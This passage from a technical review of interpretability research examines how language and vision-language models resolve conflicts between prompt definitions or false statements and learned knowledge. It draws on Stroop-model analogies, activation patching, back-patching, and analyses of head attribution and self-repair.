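Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. Mean interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Interference of this size reduces the required answer's advantage over the distractor by a factor of about 4 to 15.

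Interference also depended on the prompt's wording. It averaged 3.15 when the prompt presented the definition as a rule in a game, but 1.75 to 2.06 when the prompt presented it as part of a document. The next table divides the results by kind of redefinition. Its last column shows how much interference rose with the strength of the word's usual association.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Mean interference | Cases with interference | Slope |
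|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 70% | 0.026 |
| Unrelated meaning | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 92% | 0.202 |
| One of several meanings | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 86% | 0.150 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 84% | 0.185 |

Some of these definitions use a meaning the word already has. "Jaguar" already refers to a make of car, so that prompt selects one of two meanings the model has probably learned. The unrelated meanings test redefinition most clearly, and they caused the most interference.

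Opposites caused the least interference, and in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct the average was negative (−0.63). Wang suspects that the question's wording is responsible. Prompts about opposites ask for "a synonym of" the word, which may trigger a learned pattern for handling opposites in instruction-tuned models, while the other prompts ask for "a word related to" it. Wang did not test this explanation.

The opposites also complicate the effects of size and instruction tuning. The table below gives mean interference for the five models Wang tested in both versions. The last two columns leave out the opposites and are calculated from Wang's averages for the other three kinds.

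| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, no opposites | Instruction-tuned, no opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 | 3.02 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.67 | 2.56 | 2.05 | 4.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.71 | 1.72 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.67 | 2.26 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.33 | 1.31 | 3.06 | 2.92 |

Across all items, instruction tuning was associated with more interference in the two small models and less in the three larger ones. When the opposites are excluded, the reduction nearly disappeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and became an increase in Mistral-7B. In Wang's regression, which adjusts for prior strength and other factors, larger size and instruction tuning were both associated with less interference. But in both Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, the larger model had less interference than the smaller one only in the instruction-tuned versions, and had more in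 the base versions.

Earlier work on model size measured task performance rather than lost margins. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported that larger models of the time relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the prompt. One of their tests, Redefine, gives familiar symbols new values, such as 462 for π. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave its 1,244 questions to much newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6-terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%.

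The strongest models therefore almost always give the required answer on this test. Their margin could still shrink, as Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's did with "doctor", but Wu and Xiao measured only accuracy. Less common notation can still cause errors. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) defined AB as A + B in a test of 30 logic questions, but both ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro simplified the expression as if AB had its standard meaning.

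### How much of the usual meaning gets through

To measure the strength of a word's usual association, Wang removed the definition and simply asked for a word related to "doctor". The prior advantage is then

A = log P(distractor) − log P(required answer).

Unlike the counts of countries in training text, the prior advantage, A, measures what the model has learned, but not how the model learned it. After adjustment for word frequency, tokenisation, wording, model and other factors, interference rose by 0.114 for each unit of A. If one word has a prior advantage of 5 and another has 15, the second should show 1.14 more interference. Without the definition, the model favours the second word's distractor about 22,000 times as strongly as the first's. With the definition, that difference reduces the required answer's advantage by a further factor of only about three.

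This slope suggests that the definition weakens the influence of the usual meaning as well as raising the logit for "forest". If the definition only added a fixed bonus to that logit and left the association between "doctor" and "hospital" intact, each extra unit of prior advantage would remove a full unit from the margin, and the slope would be close to 1. The observed slope is about a ninth of that. The weakened influence resembles the partial leak from an unattended pathway in the Stroop model.

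The size of the slope is uncertain. Errors in measuring A would flatten it, and the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.21 in Wang's most cautious analysis. For opposites alone, the slope of 0.026 is indistinguishable from zero.

Wang describes the Stroop analogy as "methodological", meaning that it concerns the experiment's design and not how the model works. The design lacks a matching condition, so it can't measure facilitation. A matching prompt could define "doctor" as "hospital", with a control that defines "class" as "hospital". Wang's scale uses differences between logits, which are closer to the Stroop model's net inputs than to its response times. Facilitation and interference were equal in the net inputs in the earlier example, so the Stroop model would not necessarily predict less facilitation than interference on Wang's scale.

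### Patching the defined word and its new meaning

Wang used activation patching on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to find out where they combine a word with its definition. These experiments used only opposites and the game wording, such as "In this game, small means big", followed by a request for a synonym of "small". A neutral prompt replaced "small" with a word like "thing".

Wang ran the conflict prompt but replaced the residual stream at three positions with vectors from the neutral run. The positions were the defined word, its new meaning and the defined word's second appearance, in the question. The measure was the share of the lost margin that came back:

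recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin).

Patching all three positions restored 92% to 106% of the loss. Patching only the two appearances of the defined word, in the same layer, restored 59% to 89%.

The experiment's design partly explains the high recovery. The two prompts differ only in the defined word, so replacing both of its appearances in an early layer almost turns one prompt into the other, as Wang acknowledges. Three of the five models gave their best result in layer 2 or 3, where this problem is most serious. The results from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are more informative. Adding the position of the new meaning increased recovery from 69% to 105% in Gemma and from 59% to 92% in Qwen. The word at that position, "big", is the same in both prompts, so its vector must contain something about the word it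 defines. This is evidence that the model *binds* the two together.

The model also seems to apply the definition only when the question is about the defined word. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching only one appearance of "small" pushed the margin far below its level on the conflict prompt, while patching both recovered 89% of the lost margin. Patching only one in effect leaves a definition of "thing" and a question about "small", so the definition no longer applies.

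Wang then took the vector for the new meaning from a different item and kept the other two vectors matched. Recovery was lower than with the matching vector for every item, and average recovery was negative in every model. The table compares the effects on the two logits, measured as changes from the unpatched conflict run.

| Model | Required answer, matching meaning | Distractor, matching meaning | Required answer, other meaning | Distractor, other meaning |
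|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | −12.79 | −5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −6.97 | −11.05 | −16.48 | −13.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | −8.04 | −6.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.78 | −5.60 | −16.92 | −8.03 |
| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | −7.68 | −5.50 |

The distractor's logit fell in every case. The required answer's logit fell less than the distractor's when the new meaning matched, so the margin grew, but it fell more when the meaning came from another item, so the margin shrank. Taking all three vectors from another item had almost the same effect as changing only the new meaning. Lowering the logit of "tiny" is therefore not enough to produce "big", because the model also needs the right new meaning at the right position. Wang therefore concludes that redefinition involves binding as well as suppression.

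Plain copying could explain part of this result. A vector from another item might represent "cold" instead of "big", so a head that only copied the word at that position, without any binding, would also stop supporting "big". Wang suggests a better test, in which the replacement comes from an item with the same new meaning, such as one that defines "little" as "big". If the margin still collapsed, that would mean the model needs the link between the specific word and its meaning.

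The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for binding. The patch replaces "small" with a neutral word, which removes the main source of support for "tiny". The logit for "tiny" could fall for that reason alone, without any component suppressing it the way GPT-2 small's copy-suppression heads suppress copied tokens. A researcher could test for suppression by checking whether adding the definition lowers the logit for "tiny" while "small" stays in the prompt, and then looking for the components responsible.

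Wang argues that the behavioural and patching results concern the same competition between a word's usual meaning and its new definition. But the patching experiments used only opposites, the one kind of redefinition in which prior strength did not predict interference. They also included only items with positive interference, because the recovery formula can only be applied when there is a loss to restore. Patching words redefined with unrelated meanings, such as "doctor" to mean "forest", would connect the two sets of results more directly.

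The 1990 Stroop model also cannot bind a word to a new meaning. Its trained weights fix which response each input supports, whereas a glossary entry temporarily links two words that may never have appeared together in training. The model would need connections that change during a trial to follow such an entry.

### Later sentences that change a redefinition

A redefinition can also lose its effect when the prompt later uses one of the words. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 870 ordered pairs of words. One prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then gives it the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across all pairs, such instructions raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual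 word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the unfinished sentence. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" in its new sense, changed little. "The mouse eats crumbs" restored the model's preference for "mouse". When the instruction was instead to interpret "mouse" as "letter", the correct completion of "She put a stamp on the envelope and mailed the" was "mouse". Inserting "The mouse eats crumbs" weakened the preference for "mouse" without making "letter" more probable. Inserting "The letter eats crumbs" reversed the preference.

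Without an instruction, the inserted sentences had almost no effect. Repetition of the word can't explain the results, because "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" more probable after one instruction and less probable after the other. The sentence seems to affect the link between word and meaning that the instruction set up. But Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that completion probabilities measure only indirectly how a model interprets a word.

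### Accuracy on Stroop tests

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 54 open-weight models, with between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters, a text version of the Stroop task itself and scores their answers. A written colour label replaces the ink, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word. The human results come from an earlier study with real colours and time limits.

| | Correct, matching | Correct, conflicting | Answered with the word, conflicting |
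|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Humans | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word 33 percentage points more often than people did. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was 8.9 points, and only four of them showed it. Accuracy fell 4.3 points more from matching to conflicting trials in these nine models than in people, which could be due to chance.

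Very different mechanisms could produce these scores. A model that treated the task as repeating the word would get every matching trial right and every conflicting trial wrong. If 40% of the models did this and the rest made no errors, average accuracy on conflicting trials would be 60%, even though no model showed partial interference. The Stroop part of CogBattery has no neutral trials, so some of the gap between conditions may come from the word helping on matching trials. Because the colour and the word are both presented as text, the test also does not recreate the fact that people have had more practice reading words than naming colours.

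Interference can also occur when a model answers correctly. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on the flanker task, in which the model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, the models tended to give the correct answer a lower probability, even on trials they got right.

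The wording of the instruction can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct images of coloured words. When the word and the ink colour conflicted, the model named the ink colour correctly on 60.0% of images if the prompt just asked for the colour, but on 31.1% if a longer prompt also told it to ignore the word. With other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

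This makes it risky to infer limits of an architecture from Stroop scores. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that leading models failed the task as the list of words grew longer, and concluded that the attention architecture lacks executive control. A news release for the published version, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, includes a conversation from January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the image without instructions, recognised the Stroop task but got only 7 of 10 conflicting items right. The near-human scores of some large models in CogBattery are evidence against a general limit of transformers, at least for single items. Models could also make errors on long lists because they lose track of their position.

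Teker and colleagues added a control and examined a model's internal representations. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Its accuracy at choosing the ink colour was usually only 20% to 30% when the word named a different colour. When they scrambled the letters so that the word no longer named a colour, accuracy rose to about 78%, so most of the interference depended on the particular word rather than the presence of letters. CLIP's internal representations of the images differed more by word than by ink colour. Changing an image's representation along directions related to the word reliably shifted the model's preferences, while changing it along colour directions had much less effect.

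## Whether the order of arrival decides the outcome

In the Stroop model, a competing answer can lose and still delay the response by several cycles. A transformer shows no such delay because each run through the network, called a *forward pass*, uses every layer, even when one answer is far ahead. Some systems add a rule that stops the run early to save computation, a technique called early exit. The nearest counterpart to a processing cycle is a layer, and the nearest counterpart to response time is the layer at which an answer takes the lead and keeps it.

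### Depth as a counterpart of time

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but a model might favour Chicago. They applied the logit lens after every layer and recorded the layer from which the right answer stayed ahead. They also recorded how much of its largest lead the wrong answer had lost by the last layer.

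On capitals, both measures were generally higher when the wrong answer was tempting. OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters ranked the tempting answers above the right ones in its middle layers, but below them at the end. GPT-2, the smallest model, ranked the tempting answers higher throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, ranked the right ones higher throughout. Adding measures of this kind to the final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a similar link in a vision transformer. People took longer on groups of trials that the model solved in later layers, with a correlation of 0.80.

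The Stroop model uses the same weights in every cycle, so late information passes through the same connections as early information. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights and processes each token once, so information that reaches a token late may arrive after the only layers that could have used it.

### Context that arrives too late

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that some errors arise this way. One of its prompts includes the sentence "The capital city of Egypt was just renamed from Cairo to Beirut" and then asks whether the capital is named Beirut. The model can answer correctly only if the question's tokens draw on the representation of "Egypt" after it has been updated with the renaming. If they draw on it earlier, they get information that still links Egypt to Cairo. The paper calls this a *race condition*, a programming term for an error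 that occurs when parallel processes finish in the wrong order.

The main experiments used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters, with up to five unrelated sentences added to make the task harder. These sentences sharply lowered accuracy. Blocking attention to them in early layers raised it again, while blocking attention to the renaming sentence lowered it. Blocking either in the second half of the network had little effect. The logit lens showed the model's eventual answer from about layer 20, roughly halfway through, so context that reaches "Egypt" after that point arrives too late to change the answer.

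To test the order directly, Lepori and colleagues used *back-patching*, which makes a later layer's result available sooner:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream at one token after a late layer, such as layer 18.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the vector at that token after an early layer, such as layer 4, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run. Other tokens can now draw on the layer 18 information from layer 5 onwards.

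Back-patching "Egypt" corrected many wrong answers. But the inserted vector also passes through layers 5 to 18 a second time, and this extra processing could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers ran a frozen version, which inserts the saved vector after every layer from the early one to the late one so that no layer in between can change it. The improvement was similar, which suggests that the order mattered rather than the extra computation. They counted an attempt as successful if any pair of layers worked, which favours the method, but a comparable search with random noise helped only slightly.

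*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced back-patching and used it on two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, it could correct 32% to 66% of wrong answers, again with the best layers chosen afterwards. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes such gains to stronger recall in the early layers rather than to earlier arrival. The frozen version makes this explanation less likely for the renamed capitals, because the patched token undergoes no further recall.

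### The same entity as a name and as an image

A vision-language model converts an image into a series of vectors and processes them alongside the text tokens. Researchers can therefore present the same entity in a form that the model recognises quickly or in one that it recognises slowly. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, did this with celebrities, buildings and artworks. Each prompt begins with a false statement in text, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. It then presents the entity by name or as an image and asks about the fact in question.

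The researchers started with almost 38,000 conflicts and kept only those in which the model recognised the image and knew the true fact. This left about 1,000 to 2,600 per model. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers for the three kinds of fact with the largest differences, first with a name and then with an image.

| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
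|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 → 24.6 | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6 → 13.2 | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 → 77.2 | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 59.8 → 74.5 | 91.1 → 98.3 | 37.4 → 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 → 60.7 | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.0 → 59.9 | 80.9 → 83.4 | 24.2 → 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4 → 21.6 | 35.2 → 55.5 | 14.5 → 24.5 |

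Images led to more memorised answers in every model except Gemma-3-27B. In a simple race between the two answers, images should lead to fewer memorised answers, because the model has to recognise the tower before it can recall where the tower is, which delays the memorised answer.

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the result to delayed suppression of memorised information. When the question names the Eiffel Tower, attention in early layers links the name to the false statement, and the MLPs at that position then add less memorised information. When an image replaces the name, the link forms too late to reduce what the MLPs add. They tested this explanation on Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B using the preference margin, which is the log probability of the memorised answer minus that of the contextual one.

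Removing the MLPs at the entity's position, five layers at a time, lowered the margin for images towards the margin for names, which changed much less. The effect was largest for early layers in Gemma and Qwen, and for around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral.

The researchers then blocked attention from the entity to the false statement, starting at the first layer and extending to later layers. For names, the margin moved strongly towards the memorised answer. When they also restored the MLPs' original outputs, most of this shift disappeared, so the context had affected the answer largely by changing those outputs. For images, blocking attention had little effect.

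Like the interference score for redefined words, the margin does not show which answer's support changed. The MLPs could have added less support for Paris, as the suppression account requires, or more support for Tokyo.

For the back-patching test, Paraselli and colleagues ran the models without the false statement, saved the image's vectors from layers in the second half of the network, and inserted them into the first layer. In all three models, the share of memorised answers fell close to its level for names. Gemma reached that level with vectors from around the middle of the network, while Ministral did so only with vectors from later layers. Almost all replies still gave one of the two answers, except with vectors from the last layer in Gemma and Qwen and from about layer 30 onwards in Ministral.

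This agrees with the delay account, but damaged recall could produce the same result. If the early MLPs cannot use a vector from a late layer, the memorised answer weakens and the model gives the contextual one because it has less competition. Back-patching without a false statement in the prompt would be a useful control, since a model with intact recall should still place the tower in Paris.

### Speed of recognition or form of representation

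Earlier evidence also complicates the idea that these models recognise images slowly. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to identify the subject of an image from each layer's activations. In three LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the probes worked well only from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the models Paraselli and colleagues examined, they worked well in every layer. However, the probes had to distinguish only 50 classes from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and recognising a particular celebrity or building may take longer.

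Another of Venhoff and colleagues' results is harder to dismiss. When Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recalled facts about images of Wikipedia subjects, they used early layers at the image's position, much as they did for names. These models apparently recognise an image early enough to recall facts about it. If so, the delay may be in linking the image to a false written statement.

Paraselli and colleagues' last experiment supports this reading. They replaced the name in the false statement with an image, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". When the question showed the same image, memorised answers fell towards their usual level for names. A different image of the same entity reduced them less. When the question used the name, memorised answers became more common. Adding a second image does not make the first one faster to recognise, but two identical images match from the first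 layer. Similarity in form between the statement and the question therefore seems to matter as well as speed. Back-patching changes both, because vectors from later layers also resemble text more closely.

### When the image carries the contextual answer

In these prompts, the image only identifies the entity, and the contextual answer is in the text. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined prompts in which the image contains the contextual answer. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the", for which the memorised answer is "moon". They tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 430 such images. With the image present, the models preferred the memorised answer in only about a quarter of cases.

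The logit lens showed this conflict late in the network. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has 32 layers, attention favoured the image from about layer 15, most strongly in the last four layers. The MLPs more often favoured memory, peaking in the last layer. The 20 heads that most favoured the image gave it 61% of their attention at the last token, compared with 29% for the 20 that most favoured memory. Changing the attention of both groups of heads varied the model's share of memorised answers between 16% and 74%.

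Venhoff and colleagues found late recognition in LLaVA models, yet in these models the answer usually followed the image. Late arrival is no obstacle if attention heads in the last layers can carry the information directly to the last token. It matters in Paraselli and colleagues' prompts because the information has to reach the entity's position before the MLPs there have acted.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applied activation patching to five vision-language models and concluded that visual information is established before prior knowledge. When an image contradicted a known fact, the models' accuracy at giving that fact fell from between 86% and 96% to between 18% and 56%. This is consistent with a race, but the visual effect was also stronger, so the experiment does not show that order alone decided the outcome.

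### Speed and strength together

Cohen and colleagues had the same difficulty separating speed from practice in people, since reading is both faster and better practised than colour naming. In their model, practice strengthens connections, and stronger connections make activation build up faster. Showing the colour before the word gave it a head start without extra practice, and this barely affected reading.

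In a transformer, a head start can matter more because each layer acts only once. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 10 each add 1 to the logit for "Paris" until the false statement takes effect at the tower's position, and copying adds 4 to the logit for "Tokyo". Tokyo wins by 4 to 2 if the statement takes effect after layer 6, but Paris wins by 6 to 4 if it takes effect after layer 10. If each MLP added 2.5 instead, Paris would already have 5 after layer 6 and would win in both cases.

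Paraselli and colleagues' results suggest that strength matters in real models too. Ministral-3-8B gave the memorised country for 88.8% of buildings presented by name, a result that slow image recognition cannot explain. For celebrities' birth years, replacing the name with an image changed the share of memorised answers by at most about 3 percentage points in any model, and removing the early MLPs did not favour the contextual answer. The models also recalled birth years less reliably than occupations. Slow recognition may make little difference when the MLPs contribute little information.

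Size alone does not explain which models are affected. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference between names and images, and the same tests indicated suppression for both. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still showed a difference. An experiment closer to the early-colour experiment would insert the same vector at several depths, then scale it at a fixed depth, and compare how much each change affects the answer.

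### Written reasoning as further time

A model can also gain time by writing before it answers. Each new token requires another forward pass, and the text written so far enters that pass at the first layer. If the model writes "Eiffel Tower" after processing the image, the name carries information from the last layer back to the first, much as back-patching does.

Paraselli and colleagues tested this by prompting models to name the entity, reason for three or four sentences and then answer. The table shows the percentage of memorised answers, first without this reasoning and then with it.

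| Model | Entity as name | Entity as image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 → 15.3 | 35.6 → 42.6 | 24.1 → 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.2 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 27.2 → 15.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1 → 2.5 | 62.0 → 33.1 | 30.0 → 30.6 |

Reasoning made Ministral rely much more on the context, and the increase was equal for names and images. The difference between names and images narrowed only in Gemma, and only because memorised answers became more common for names. If slow recognition were the only cause, writing the name should have removed most of the difference. However, the image stays in the prompt, and later tokens can still use what the MLPs added at its position.

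Reasoning may also strengthen the memorised answer. In tests without conflicting information, Venhoff and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on facts about images from 28% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 36% to 48% for Pixtral-12B, though it did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B. Extra time can therefore help a model recall the fact as well as use the false statement.

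## Whether head-level evidence can show two separate pathways

Much of the evidence for competing processes in transformers comes from the signs of logit contributions. Some heads favour "London" and others favour "Warsaw", which suggests that copying competes with recall. Ortu and colleagues applied this reasoning to whole attention and MLP blocks. They count a block as supporting the contextual mechanism if it adds more to the contextual answer's logit than to the memorised answer's, and as suppressing it otherwise. This comparison measures a block's effect on two tokens, but that effect could arise without two separate processes.

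### A shared output by design

Every transformer has a counterpart to the Stroop model's shared response units, because all contributions end in the same set of logits. This holds whether the model has two isolated pathways or every head handles both context and memory, so it can't show that the pathways are separate. Competition through softmax can't show this either. After "Tomorrow we expect", a higher probability for "rain" leaves less for "snow", but that doesn't mean the model has a separate pathway for each word.

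Separation before the output is more informative. Removing the intermediate units of the Stroop model's word pathway would end the word's influence on every response and leave the colour's influence intact. Ortu and colleagues found a partial separation in the early layers of GPT-2 small. The memorised answer, "Apple", was most visible at the word "iPhone", and the contextual answer, "Google", was most visible at the word "Google". The second result is unsurprising because the vector at that position starts out as the vector for "Google". The same later heads could still carry both answers to the last token, even if the answers are separated by position in early layers.

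### Controls for the sign of a head

Head attribution subtracts one answer's logit from the other's, so almost every head will favour one of them. If the signs were random, about 192 of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads would favour each answer. If the scores also followed a normal distribution, the most extreme head on each side would typically be about three standard deviations from the mean. Ranking the heads would therefore produce a top "memory head" and a top "context head" even if neither had that function.

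Averaging over many prompts removes accidental preferences for particular cities, and the strongest heads that Yu and colleagues found were consistent across batches. But copy-suppression heads still look like memory heads after averaging, because the contextual answer appears in the prompt and the memorised answer usually does not.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tested whether opposition to a losing token is specific to that token. Oskin used pairs of positions in ordinary text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. At the position where a token lost, Oskin divided the total negative contribution to its logit by the total positive contribution. The table compares this ratio with those for another plausible token and a random one.

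| Model | Losing token | Another candidate | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 (1 billion) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

In GPT-2, the losing token was suppressed no more than the winning one. Removing the eight components that most lowered each token's logit raised the losing token's logit by 1.6 and the winning token's by 1.8. The losing token's total was usually still positive, but lower than the winning token's. A list of components that lower the logit for "London" is therefore weak evidence of a process that specifically suppresses "London", unless the components that lower the logit for "Madrid" have a clearly smaller effect.

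Oskin's result does not rule out copy suppression in conflict prompts, because the test used ordinary text and components smaller than whole heads, and McDougall and colleagues had shown directly that L10H7 lowers the logit of the token it attends to. The result does show why attribution needs a baseline. The next table lists four controls for a head that supposedly recalls Warsaw.

| Control | Example | Expected result for a recall head |
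|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answer | Also measure the logit for "Madrid" | The head raises Warsaw relative to both London and Madrid |
| Agreement | State that the capital of Poland is Warsaw | The head still raises Warsaw |
| New domain | Ask about companies or languages | A general memory head raises the memorised answer here too |
| Separate logits | Silence the head and record both answers | Warsaw falls and London changes little |

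The agreement control separates recall from suppression, since a suppression head would lower "Warsaw" once the prompt contains it. The new-domain control tests whether a head recalls facts in general. A head that recalls only geography could fail this control and still belong to a pathway for geographical facts. Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4b may be such a head, because reversing it favoured the contextual answer for capitals but not for the mixed facts in CounterFact.

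### When later components compensate

The fourth control is harder to interpret than it looks, because silencing a head measures its total effect and not just its direct effect on the logits. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines the difference as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who relied on removal alone would underestimate the head's contribution by more than half.

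*The Hydra Effect* used factual prompts without a conflict. When the researchers removed attention in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing an attention layer that adds 4 to London's logit would lower it by only 1.2. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of units, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

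Some self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the remaining contributions. Suppose a token has a logit of 10, of which the removed head supplied 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. It recommends holding the normalisation fixed or replacing a head's output with one from other text, because setting the output to zero changes the vector's length most. Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

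Testing one head at a time could miss a pathway if other heads compensate for the one removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, where three heads do most of the copying of the correct name. Removing all three lowered that name's lead over the other by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together had 1.9 times as much effect as the sum of the separate effects.

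Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. They therefore measured how much each head's importance grew after they removed the three main heads. When heads were ranked by this growth, a known backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The figure then fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed and not just on how much they disturbed the model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies a similar control to a vision model, using changes that match the removal of a block in size and location but are unrelated to what the block computed. It also concludes that compensation depends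 on the block's content.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes the idea that backups are dormant. It studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. The researchers first found one or two neurons that supplied about half of each model's preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contributions of later components. For 68 of the 81 later components tested, the contribution followed a straight line:

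contribution = own + γ · λ.

"Own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the component's fixed response to the signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the normal model, the component contributes −1, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes +0.5, which looks like a backup switching on, although the same formula applies in both cases. A component's contribution can therefore change sign after a removal even if the component does not belong to a second pathway held in reserve. This may also explain some of the role changes that Li and colleagues observed, though nobody has tested it on conflict prompts.

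Even a set of heads that passes every removal test may not be the only set that does. Oskin searched for the smallest sets of components that could reproduce a prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. Searches from two different starting points often found overlapping sets, but about a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. In a more systematic demonstration described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Finding some heads that are sufficient for recall and others that are sufficient for copying would therefore not show that the model normally uses separate pathways for the two.

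### One distribution from several kinds of evidence

A rival reading is that the model estimates a single probability distribution for the next token, using both its training and the prompt as evidence. This would not require competing processes. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for prompts that contain solved examples. A training document usually keeps to one topic and style, so a model that predicts it well must infer what kind of document it is. The model can similarly infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

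For the Poland prompt, the relevant question would be what kind of text opens by saying that the capital is London. It might be a quiz, a work of fiction or a simple error, and each makes a different continuation likely. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with what the model expected beforehand:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

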